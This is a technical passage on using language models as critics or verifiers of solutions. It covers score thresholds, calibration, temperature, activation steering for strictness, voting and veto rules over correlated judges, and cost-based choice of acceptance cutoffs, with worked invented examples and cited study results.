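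A third score is the share of repeated runs that accept the solution. It needs no access to probabilities and includes variation between the critic's written analyses. Each run adds computation, and ten runs allow only eleven different scores. If a critic would accept a solution 80% of the time, the share from ten runs will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. More runs reduce this noise, but they can't reveal an error that the critic misses every time.

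The easiest option is to ask the critic how confident it is. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence was well above their rate of correct verdicts. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make stated confidence even less accurate.

Scores can also come from the content of the critic's analysis. Qi and colleagues combined several features, including the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict and the share of quotations that appear in the source. This needed no further model calls and ranked right verdicts above wrong ones 72% to 91% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini on the public test sets. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces the number with one of five grades: "refuted", "unverified", "partial", "supported" or "verified". A program rather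 than a model computes the grade from checks on separate claims, and the user can put the cutoff between any two grades.

A critic's token probabilities and its stated confidence are not interchangeable, because either can be accurate when the other is not (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Some scores also describe confidence in the verdict instead of the chance that the solution is correct. A critic that is 90% confident in a rejection gives the solution a 10% chance of being correct, so the user has to subtract the confidence from 1 for every rejection before applying a threshold.

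### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a critic scores 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Score | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 10 | 120 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 20 | 40 | 0.66 | 33% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 40 | 24 | 0.89 | 63% |
| 0.95 or above | 130 | 16 | 0.98 | 89% |

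To find the error rates at a threshold, count the incorrect solutions at or above it and the correct solutions below it.

| Threshold | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 16 of 200 (8%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 1.79 | −0.51 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 prevents 40 false acceptances and causes 20 false rejections. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents only 24 more false acceptances and causes 40 more false rejections. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

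The sensitivity d' barely changes, because the threshold is only a cutoff on the scores. None of these thresholds brings both error rates below 10%.

A chosen threshold, like a chosen prompt, needs to be tested on new solutions, because it may have met the false acceptance limit by luck on the set used to choose it. For example, a critic that accepts 16 of 200 incorrect solutions has a false acceptance rate of 8%, which meets a 10% limit, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 5% to 13%.

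With access to the model's raw outputs, a user can build the threshold into the verdict. Let p be the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and a critic that always gives the likelier answer accepts when they are above 0. Subtracting 1.39 from the log-odds makes it accept only when p is above 0.80. Dong and colleagues tested a constant of this kind on models that were deciding when to act, not checking solutions. Chosen from fifty labeled examples, the constant worked as well as changing the model's internal activations in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The direction of the shift also has to suit the task. When they pushed five models toward acting on five benchmarks, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations.

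With two thresholds, a critic can accept, reject, or pass uncertain cases to a person. Qi and colleagues tried passing cases to people with GPT-5.4-mini's checks of job details, using a single threshold on confidence in the verdict. Human reviewers received 22.9% of the verdicts, including 87.7% of the wrong ones, and 97.1% of the remaining verdicts were right. The study used the threshold that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so new data may give slightly worse results.

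### Calibrating the score

Setting a threshold only requires that the critic tend to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. Calibration matters when somebody reads the score as a probability, such as when deciding how much to trust a single solution. If a critic is calibrated, then about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8, for example, are correct.

1. Split the labeled solutions into a fitting set and a checking set, keeping all solutions to one problem on the same side.
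2. Sort the fitting set into bins by score.
3. In each bin, compare the average score with the share of solutions that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of solutions.
4. Fit a correction that turns raw scores into probabilities.
5. Apply the correction to the checking set and repeat the comparison there.

Applying the third step to the invented critic shows that it is overconfident. Solutions in the second bin score 0.66 on average, but only 33% are correct. The weighted gaps are 0.040, 0.049, 0.042 and 0.033, so the ECE is about 0.16.

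A common correction is Platt scaling, which fits two constants, A and B, in

corrected log-odds = A × raw log-odds + B

A = 0.87 and B = −1.29 fit the four bin averages almost exactly. The corrected scores are 0.08, 0.33, 0.63 and 0.89, which match the shares of correct solutions. Most of the correction comes from B, which lowers every score to offset the critic's bias toward acceptance.

The corrected scores keep the same order as the raw ones, so the critic is no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The thresholds 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.22, 0.48 and 0.78, and the error rates stay the same. If incorrect solutions score as high as correct ones, Platt scaling can only show that the score is uninformative.

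A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not evidence of a good critic. If 70% of the solutions in a set are correct, a critic that scores every solution 0.7 has an ECE of zero but cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The ECE also depends on the width of the bins, and most bins can be nearly empty when the scores cluster together.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares stated confidence, agreement across ten runs, and a linear probe. The probe is a simple formula that uses a model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes at each token, to predict whether its verdict is right. The judges picked the better of two responses, so the results don't cover accepting or rejecting a single answer. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges.

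| Score | Qwen 32B, correctness set | Llama 70B, correctness set | Qwen 32B, RewardBench | Llama 70B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| Share of ten runs | 0.145 | 0.208 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.106 | 0.067 |

On the correctness set, the probe was much better calibrated and used about a tenth of the compute of ten runs, but Radharapu and colleagues had trained it on the same kind of data. On RewardBench, where the judges were right more often, the probe was too cautious and stated confidence looked well calibrated. The researchers attribute this to the easier test set, on which the overconfident judges' accuracy happened to nearly match their stated confidence.

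### When a calibrated score misleads

A critic's calibration depends on the solutions used to fit it. The invented critic's corrected scores are accurate for a set that is half correct. If the kinds of solutions stay the same but only 30% are correct, the share of correct solutions falls from 89% to 78% in the top bin and from 63% to 42% in the bin below it. A score of 0.63 still marks the same kind of solution, but it now overstates the chance that the solution is correct.

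A user who knows the new base rate can correct for this by adding to B the log-odds of the new base rate minus the log-odds of the old one. Here that is ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.5/0.5) = −0.85, so B goes from −1.29 to −2.14.

A new generator causes a harder problem because the incorrect solutions change. Suppose a stronger generator's errors are more convincing, and 40% of its incorrect solutions now score 0.95 or above instead of 8%. Even with half the solutions correct, the share correct in the top bin falls from 89% to 62%, and the false acceptance rate at that threshold is 40%. Adjusting for the base rate can't fix this. Since critics tend to miss more of a stronger generator's errors, a user who upgrades the generator needs new labels for its solutions.

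For each problem, *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines a separate chance that a solution with a given score is correct, based on the solutions that one generator produces for that problem. A score can therefore be calibrated on average and still be too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. A user can check for this by repeating the bin comparison at each difficulty level.

Scores for single steps depend on the generator. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates process reward models by having a generator continue from each step many times and counting how often it reaches a right answer. A calibrated score of 0.9 then means that this generator would probably reach a right answer from that step. The step itself may still be wrong, since a strong generator might recover from a mistake.

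*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also found that these scores overestimate the chance of success. Its correction predicts a range instead of one probability, so a user can act on a cautious lower bound. In tests on MATH-500 and harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the correction substantially improved calibration for scorers whose ranking was already reliable.

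### Temperature

Changing the temperature may affect how well a critic separates correct from incorrect answers, as well as move its criterion. The best evidence comes from question answering. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* ran three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, using the average log-probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. As temperature rose, the criterion moved steadily toward caution, and the area under the ROC curve increased by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and question set.

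The rise in sensitivity did not come from better answers. On one question set, the base version of Llama 3 8B answered 59.2% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest. Higher temperatures spread out the log-probabilities and so separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, but they also changed the answers. A critic judges a fixed solution that someone else wrote, so these results may not apply to critics.

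When a critic answers in one word, the effect of sampling temperature can be calculated. If L is the log-odds of "Yes" at a temperature of 1, the critic accepts the solution at temperature T with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T)). A solution whose "Yes" has a probability of 0.80 at a temperature of 1 is accepted 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. For solutions with a probability below 0.5, raising the temperature moves the acceptance rate up toward 50%. Higher temperatures therefore add noise, which lowers sensitivity, but leave the threshold at 0.5. When the critic writes an analysis first, the temperature also changes the analysis, so its effect has to be measured.

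Temperature scaling is a calibration method that divides the log-odds by a fitted constant, which is the same as Platt scaling with the intercept B fixed at 0. It can make a critic less confident overall, but it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a lean toward acceptance.

### Changing strictness inside the model

With an open model, researchers can also change the hidden states directly. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou and colleagues computed a direction in the hidden states that makes a critic stricter. They had the critic check each of 500 solutions with a known first error 16 times. They kept only the solutions where at least one run accepted every step and at least one run correctly located the first error, so that both outcomes came from the same faulty step.

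The critic checks each step in its own paragraph. Zhou and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the critic discussed the faulty step. They computed a strictness direction by subtracting the average state of the runs that accepted the step from the average state of the runs that rejected it. They also computed a leniency direction from 500 correct solutions, subtracting the average for runs that wrongly rejected a step from the average for runs that accepted it.

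The method adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state at every paragraph break, then rescales the result to the hidden state's original length. On competition problems from ProcessBench, the strictness direction at its best setting cut Qwen3-8B's acceptances of flawed solutions by a third, and the leniency direction cut its rejections of correct ones by 56.5%. The effects varied smoothly with the multiple.

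Adding the strictness direction for every solution makes the critic more likely to reject correct and incorrect solutions alike, so it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, as raising a threshold does. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose the direction separately for each solution. They train a small network to estimate the chance that the solution is correct from the critic's hidden states for the problem and solution. If the estimate is low, they add the strictness direction, and if it is high, they add the leniency direction. In between, they change nothing. They also add nothing at paragraph breaks where the hidden state already points in the chosen direction. The table compares one unsteered run, a majority vote over several runs, and this routed steering. The third column counts an error as found only if the critic identifies the first faulty step, so it is a stricter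 measure than the share of incorrect solutions rejected.

| Test set and critic | Method | Errors found | Correct solutions accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (MATH problems), Qwen3-8B | One run | 66.8% | 85.0% | 74.8% |
| | Vote over 4 runs | 69.5% | 86.3% | 77.0% |
| | Routed steering | 68.7% | 86.9% | 76.7% |
| Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B with reasoning | One run | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1% |
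| | Vote over 8 runs | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2% |
| | Routed steering | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4% |
| Hard2Verify, FARE-20B | One run | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| | Vote over 8 runs | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7% |
| | Routed steering | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1% |

Routed steering raised Qwen3-8B's balanced F1, averaged over all four parts of ProcessBench, from 69.9% to 72.3%. Voting over four runs scored about the same but took four times the computation. Steering raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 25.1% to 29.7%.

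FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for judging, improved most clearly on both correct and incorrect solutions. But Hard2Verify has only 42 correct solutions, so the rise from 76.2% to 81.0% is two more solutions accepted. The gain in errors found is more solid, at about 14 of the 158 incorrect solutions. Qwen3-8B with reasoning found more errors but accepted slightly fewer correct solutions, so routing doesn't always improve both. The ProcessBench gains may be somewhat optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues chose the layers partly by results on one part of ProcessBench. For Qwen3-8B, they also set the strength separately for easier and harder parts.

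### Whether the verdict precedes the check

The paragraph break comes before the critic has written anything about the step, so the hidden state there can help show whether the written check only justifies a verdict already reached. Zhou and colleagues found that a linear classifier could use that state to predict whether a run would accept or reject the step, and that changing the state changed the verdict.

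Steering also changed the critic's written checks. In one example, the unsteered critic accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The steered critic redid the arithmetic, got x + 59 and rejected the step. In another, the steered critic expanded an equation that the unsteered critic had only copied, and found that a coefficient was wrong.

The steered critic found the error by calculating, so the direction might instead control how carefully the critic checks, and the verdict would follow from what it finds. The hidden state before the check would then predict the verdict without containing it. The leniency direction is harder to explain this way, since it mainly made the critic stop treating matters of wording as errors.

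A more direct test would be to stop the critic at the paragraph break and sample many continuations from there. If nearly all of them reach the same verdict, the check adds little. If they split, the verdict still depends on what the critic writes next, and a score from repeated runs will carry information that the probability of the final "Yes" lacks.

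## Combining several verdicts

You can get several verdicts on one solution by running the same critic repeatedly or by asking different critics. The usual way to combine them is to reject the solution if enough of the verdicts are rejections. The threshold can be a single rejection, more than half (a majority vote), or a number in between (a veto by a few), such as 4 out of 14.

With a fixed set of verdicts, requiring fewer rejections to reject a solution lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection, as moving a threshold does. Adding verdicts can also help the combined critic tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but only if the verdicts are wrong on different solutions.

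### Three runs of one critic

Suppose the invented critic, with 40% false acceptance and 5% false rejection, judges every solution three times, and one objection is enough to reject. If the runs are independent, an incorrect solution passes all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. A correct solution draws at least one objection with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The last column of the table gives the results without assuming that runs on incorrect solutions are independent.

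| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c | False acceptance with blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 40% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Any of three runs rejects | 6.4% | 14.3% | 2.59 | −0.23 | 21% |
| At least two of three reject | 35.2% | 0.7% | 2.82 | 1.03 | 32.5% |

If the runs are independent, both rules raise d' but move the criterion in opposite directions. A majority vote pushes an error rate below 50% toward zero and one above 50% toward 100%, so a critic that accepts 60% of incorrect solutions would accept 65% after a majority vote of three. The majority vote barely changes the invented critic's main weakness, false acceptance.

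### Why extra runs stop helping

A critic's errors usually recur on the same solutions. Suppose the invented critic always accepts the same 20% of incorrect solutions, its blind spot, and accepts each of the others 25% of the time. Its overall false acceptance rate is still 40%. Of 1,000 incorrect solutions, the first run accepts 400, of which 200 are in the blind spot. About 250 of the 400 also pass the second run, and about 212 of those pass the third. False acceptance is therefore about 21% after three runs, and more runs cannot bring it below 20%.

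Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case, in which each incorrect solution has its own probability α of passing a run. The share that passes k runs is the average of αᵏ. Assuming independence instead raises the average α to the power k, which underestimates this share whenever α varies. The solutions that pass the early runs mostly have a high α, so the errors left for each later run are harder for the critic to catch.

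If the critic never rejects a correct solution, its precision can't exceed a / (a + (1 − a)s), where a is the share of solutions that are correct and s is the share of incorrect solutions in the blind spot. If half the solutions are correct and 20% of the incorrect ones are in the blind spot, precision can't exceed 83%.

Even without a complete blind spot, assuming independence can greatly underestimate the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. In one of Han's calculations, half the solutions are correct, the critic accepts 30% of the incorrect ones, and two verdicts on the same incorrect solution have a correlation of 0.3. After five runs, 4.7% of the accepted solutions are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected under independence. Han checked the method on simulated data, not on real critics.

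Extra runs can even lower precision if the critic also rejects correct solutions. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the invented critic independently rejects 5% of the correct ones on each run. Its precision rises from 70% after one run to 80% after three, then falls to slightly below 70% after fifteen. Another run raises precision only if it rejects a larger share of the incorrect solutions accepted so far than of the correct ones. The second run rejects 37.5% of those incorrect solutions, the third 15% and the fourth only 4.4%, which is less than the 5% of correct solutions it rejects.

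False rejections can also recur across runs. If the critic always rejects 4% of correct solutions and rejects each of the others about 1% of the time, rejecting on any objection in three runs raises its false rejection rate from 5% to only 7%. Correlation between runs therefore limits both the benefit and the harm of this rule, and the net result depends on which of the two errors recurs more.

Two runs are enough to estimate the correlation. Let m₁ be the share of incorrect solutions that one run accepts and m₂ the share that both accept. The correlation is

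(m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

For the invented critic, this is (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.38. Han recommends measuring it on the generator's own errors. Finding the size of the blind spot takes many more runs. In Han's simulations, after five runs, a critic that always accepted 10% of the errors looked almost the same as one that accepted that 10% with probability 0.97. The two could be told apart after fifty runs.

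### Pessimistic verification

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* applies the any-objection rule to proofs in three forms:

- The simple form repeats the check of the whole proof several times.
- The vertical form splits the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check on each. The critic still gets the whole proof, but its instructions are to look for errors only in the chunk.
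- The progressive form checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as a check finds an error, so proofs with obvious errors cost little.

The researchers mainly tested the progressive form with up to three rounds, or seven checks, and a minimum chunk size of six lines. On the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, it raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833. False acceptance fell from about 34%, the rate implied by the balanced F1, to 18.4%, while false rejection rose from 8.3% to 15.0%.

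Most of this change was in the criterion. GPT-5-mini's c fell from 0.49 to 0.07, while its d' rose only from 1.80 to 1.94. The true rise in d' may be larger, because many of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections turned out to be right when checked by hand.

The next table compares the number of tokens used per proof by one check, twelve repeated checks and the progressive form. Input tokens are given less weight because they are cheaper.

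| Critic | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| | Twelve repeated checks | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| | Progressive | 0.85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| | Twelve repeated checks | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| | Progressive | 0.79 | 11,680 |

The progressive form came close to the score of twelve repeated checks with GPT-5-mini and slightly exceeded it with Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a fifth to a third as many tokens. Checking smaller pieces probably finds errors that rereading the whole proof would miss again.

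The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview revise its proofs until one of these checks found no error. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 13 of 42 points with no checking, 17 with twelve repeated checks and 22 with a progressive check of up to four rounds. Six problems are too few to rank the methods reliably, and one proof scored two points lower with either kind of checking than with none.

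### Why majority voting barely helped

On 300 of the IMO-GradingBench proofs, adding more runs barely changed performance under majority voting but kept improving it under the any-objection rule. The proposed explanation is that a critic is unlikely to find an error in a proof on any single run. For example, if a critic detects a certain flaw on 20% of its runs, it has a 93% chance of detecting it at least once in twelve runs. A majority vote requires at least seven detections, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

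The any-objection rule also depends on critics rarely objecting to correct proofs. The researchers argue that such objections are rare, because models usually give a sound explanation when they point to an error. Their hand review supports this for the stronger models but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A majority vote is more useful when the main problem is occasional, random false rejection. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Hard2Verify, for example, voting over eight runs made Qwen3-8B with reasoning accept more correct solutions but hardly changed the share of errors it found.

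### A veto by 4 of 14 judges

Different models might miss different errors, which would make their combined verdicts more useful than repeated runs of one model. Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of the 14 critics that judged feedback on student programs. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four rejections were enough to reject a comment, the critics together rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

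The veto has a d' of 1.20, compared with 1.08 for a typical single critic in the study. The improvement is small for 14 times as many verdicts, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

The gain was small because the critics often missed the same invalid comments. About 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 critics, even after the researchers had recovered many of the missing verdicts. If the critics had been independent and each had accepted 80% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have accepted the same one only about 4% of the time. Their errors on valid comments seem to have been more spread out. They unanimously accepted about 58% of these, close to the 56% expected from independent critics that each accept 96%, although missing verdicts also lower the 58%.

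A rule that rejected a comment whenever any of the 14 objected would therefore have accepted about a quarter of the invalid comments and rejected up to 42% of the valid ones. At 42%, its d' would be about 0.85, lower than a typical single critic's.

Missing verdicts also affect voting rules differently. The majority rule accepted a comment if at least eight critics called it valid, so it effectively counted a missing verdict as a rejection. A comment with seven acceptances, one rejection and six missing verdicts would be rejected. The veto counted only actual rejections, so it would accept the same comment.

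Jain and colleagues used the votes to estimate what share of each generator's comments were valid. With 9.7% of verdicts missing, the majority vote's estimate was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. Matching verdicts to comments more flexibly cut the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. Missing verdicts had little effect on the veto, whose largest error was 2.8 points after this change. Treating a missing verdict as acceptance was safe here partly because more than nine in ten comments were valid. On a set of mostly incorrect solutions, it could cause many false acceptances.

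### How many votes a panel is worth

The number of effective votes is a summary of how much judges' errors coincide. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If φ is 0, every judge counts fully. As k grows, the number approaches 1/φ, so adding judges has a limit.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between nine judges from seven model families. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the reference. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. No larger panel of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of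 the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%.

Some of that correlation may come from the labels. Where people disagree about an answer, several judges can reasonably differ from the majority, and the calculation counts this as a shared error. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and was equivalent to about 2 independent votes. Kohli warns that correlation may differ in tasks such as code review.

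Repeated runs of one model can be worth even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose between two responses and found that errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated runs of Qwen3 models, and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, three runs are equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Going from one run to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The gain from repeated checks of proofs was much larger, perhaps because a reasoning model searches a long proof differently each time and because one objection was enough to reject a proof.

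Effective votes combine all errors, so they can't show whether a panel will reduce false acceptance. Jain and colleagues' critics seem to have shared false acceptances much more than false rejections. A user should calculate φ separately for incorrect and correct solutions.

### Mixing model families

Models from different companies make many of the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

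Two other studies had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Model family made a clear difference on one data set, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.36 votes there. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels were less accurate than independent judges would have been.

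*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case where a second model family did prevent errors. A group of models searched for a proof of an open problem, and Gemini and GPT models checked the attempts. In three of twelve checks, the Gemini verifier approved a claimed solution and the GPT verifier rejected it. With only the Gemini verifier, the system would have announced a solution in each of those three cases.

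The paper credits disagreement between the verifiers with blocking three claims, but only the Gemini verifier approved anything in the twelve checks. The GPT verifier would have blocked the same claims on its own, as would a critic that rejects everything. The case shows the value of a stricter second critic, but this can't be separated from the value of using a different model family. There is a stronger reason to use a different family when the critic would otherwise resemble the model whose solutions it checks, because Jin and colleagues found that models were especially likely to accept their own errors about medical images.

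### When rejecting on any objection is the wrong rule

Rejecting a solution after a single objection is most harmful when the critic already rejects many correct solutions. GPT-4o, asked for a yes-or-no verdict on MBPP programs, accepted 3.7% of the buggy programs and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. Under this rule, three independent runs would raise the false rejection rate to 74% and could lower false acceptance by at most 3.7 percentage points. A majority vote or a lower rejection threshold would suit this critic better.

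Weak critics are also a poor choice if their objections are mostly unfounded and vary between runs, because each run adds new false rejections. Most of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reviewed rejections were unfounded, yet its balanced F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.79 under the progressive check. Balanced F1 can rise even when false rejections increase, so a user searching for rare correct proofs may still lose too many of them.

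A user can cap the false rejection rate and choose the voting threshold that rejects the most incorrect solutions within that cap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tested this with gpt-oss-120b and a 5% cap. On two of its three test sets, a single run was over the cap, so rejecting a solution whenever any of several runs rejected it would have exceeded the cap too. Setting a threshold on the share of 16 runs that rejected a solution did better, but adding more runs brought little gain.

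The researchers instead check each objection before it counts. In the first stage, the critic lists possible errors in the whole solution, in its halves and in its quarters. In the second, a separate call judges one objection at a time, with the full solution in view, and labels it not real, minor or substantial. Each objection gets 16 such judgments, and the solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any objection receives. One confirmed error is enough to reject a solution, but an unfounded objection leads to rejection only if repeated checks wrongly confirm it.

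The table shows the share of incorrect solutions that each method rejected while staying within the 5% cap. A zero means that the method could meet the cap only by accepting every solution.

| Method, with gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Share of 16 runs | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Each objection checked | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
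| Each objection checked by a trained model | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Putnam100 has problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, and FirstProof-Eval has research-level problems. Checking objections takes more calls than a single run, but on FirstProof-Eval it also beat voting at every token budget tested when both used the same number of tokens. It still depends on the first stage finding the error, which is why training the second stage did not improve results on Hard2Verify.

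These percentages are less precise than they look. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the numbers of correct solutions as 50, 37 and 35, so a 5% cap allows two false rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the others. (The 37 for Hard2Verify is five fewer than Pandit and colleagues' published rates imply.) The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they reported results, so a user would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The large gains on Putnam100 need particular caution because its correct solutions are official ones and its incorrect solutions come from language models, so a critic could separate some of them by style.

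## Choosing the balance from its costs and correcting reported scores

A user can move a critic toward accepting or rejecting with a prompt, a threshold or a voting rule. How far to move it depends on what each error costs. Let A be the cost of passing a wrong solution and R the cost of rejecting a correct one. If a solution has probability p of being correct, accepting it costs (1 − p)A on average and rejecting it costs pR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

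p > A / (A + R)

If accepting a wrong solution is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, then A = 9R and the critic should accept only when p is above 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of A to R, so their absolute values aren't needed.

The rule needs a calibrated probability. The invented critic, tested on 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions, gave its top scores to 130 correct and 16 incorrect ones, so 89% of that group is correct. At A = 9R, accepting the whole group costs 16 × 9R = 144R and rejecting it costs 130R, so rejecting it is slightly better.

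If a person can check solutions reliably, the user can ask that person to check a solution instead of accepting or rejecting it directly. This is worthwhile when the cost of a check, H, is less than both the expected cost of accepting, (1 − p)A, and the expected cost of rejecting, pR. With R = 1, A = 9 and H = 0.5, the user should reject below p = 0.5, accept above p = 0.94 and send the rest to the person.

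For a critic that returns only a verdict, the user can compare total costs. The table sets R = 1 and uses the invented critic with a d' of 1.90, which judges 700 correct and 300 incorrect solutions.

| Policy | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost if A = 1 | Cost if A = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with c = 0.70 | 120 | 35 | 155 | 1,115 |
| Critic with c = 0 | about 51 | about 120 | about 170 | about 580 |
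| Critic with c = −0.70 | 15 | 280 | 295 | 415 |
| Accept everything | 300 | 0 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

When wrong solutions are nine times as costly, the lenient critic is worse than having no critic and rejecting everything. If the two distributions of evidence are normal with equal width, the cheapest criterion is

c = ln(aR / ((1 − a)A)) / d'

where a is the base rate. Here it is −0.71 for A = 9R and 0.45 for equal costs.

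### Filtering drafts

When a generator can keep writing drafts until the critic accepts one, a false rejection only means writing another draft. Suppose 60% of the generator's drafts are right. A lenient critic with 40% false acceptance and 5% false rejection accepts 73% of all drafts, made up of 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% that are right and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% that are wrong. An accepted answer therefore takes 1/0.73 ≈ 1.4 drafts on average and has a 57/73 ≈ 78% chance of being right.

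| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain | Drafts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 5% | 78% | 18 points | 1.4 |
| Strict | 10% | 25% | 92% | 32 points | 2.0 |

The two critics have nearly the same d', so the strict one is roughly the lenient one with a lower criterion. The strict critic is the better choice when a wrong answer is worse than having to generate and check about five drafts.

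Verifier gain (the critic's precision minus the generator's accuracy) is the expected improvement in accuracy if the generator can keep redrafting until the critic accepts. Lu and colleagues tested it by running this loop with 144 pairs of generator and critic, allowing up to ten drafts and keeping the last one if the critic accepted none. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement much better with ten drafts than with three. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the critic came from another model family.

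The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard, which makes the critic look better than it is. Suppose instead that the generator is right 95% of the time on half the problems and 25% of the time on the other half, so its average is still 60%, and that both critics keep the same error rates on each half. A problem that needs a second or third draft is then probably a hard one, so an answer accepted late is less likely to be right.

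| Draft that the critic accepts | Chance it is right, lenient critic | Chance it is right, strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 92% |
| Second | 56% | 86% |
| Third | 47% | 79% |

With no limit on drafts, every hard problem eventually gets an accepted answer. Overall accuracy is then 71% with the lenient critic and 85% with the strict one, instead of 78% and 92%. More drafts can't remove false acceptances, because each new wrong draft has the same chance of passing as the last. If the generator never solves a problem, the loop ends in a false acceptance unless the critic rejects every wrong draft or the user sets a limit.

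Under the cost rule, if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and giving no answer does neither, an answer has to be at least 80% likely to be right. Someone using the strict critic should therefore stop after two drafts, and someone using the lenient critic shouldn't use any of the answers it accepts.

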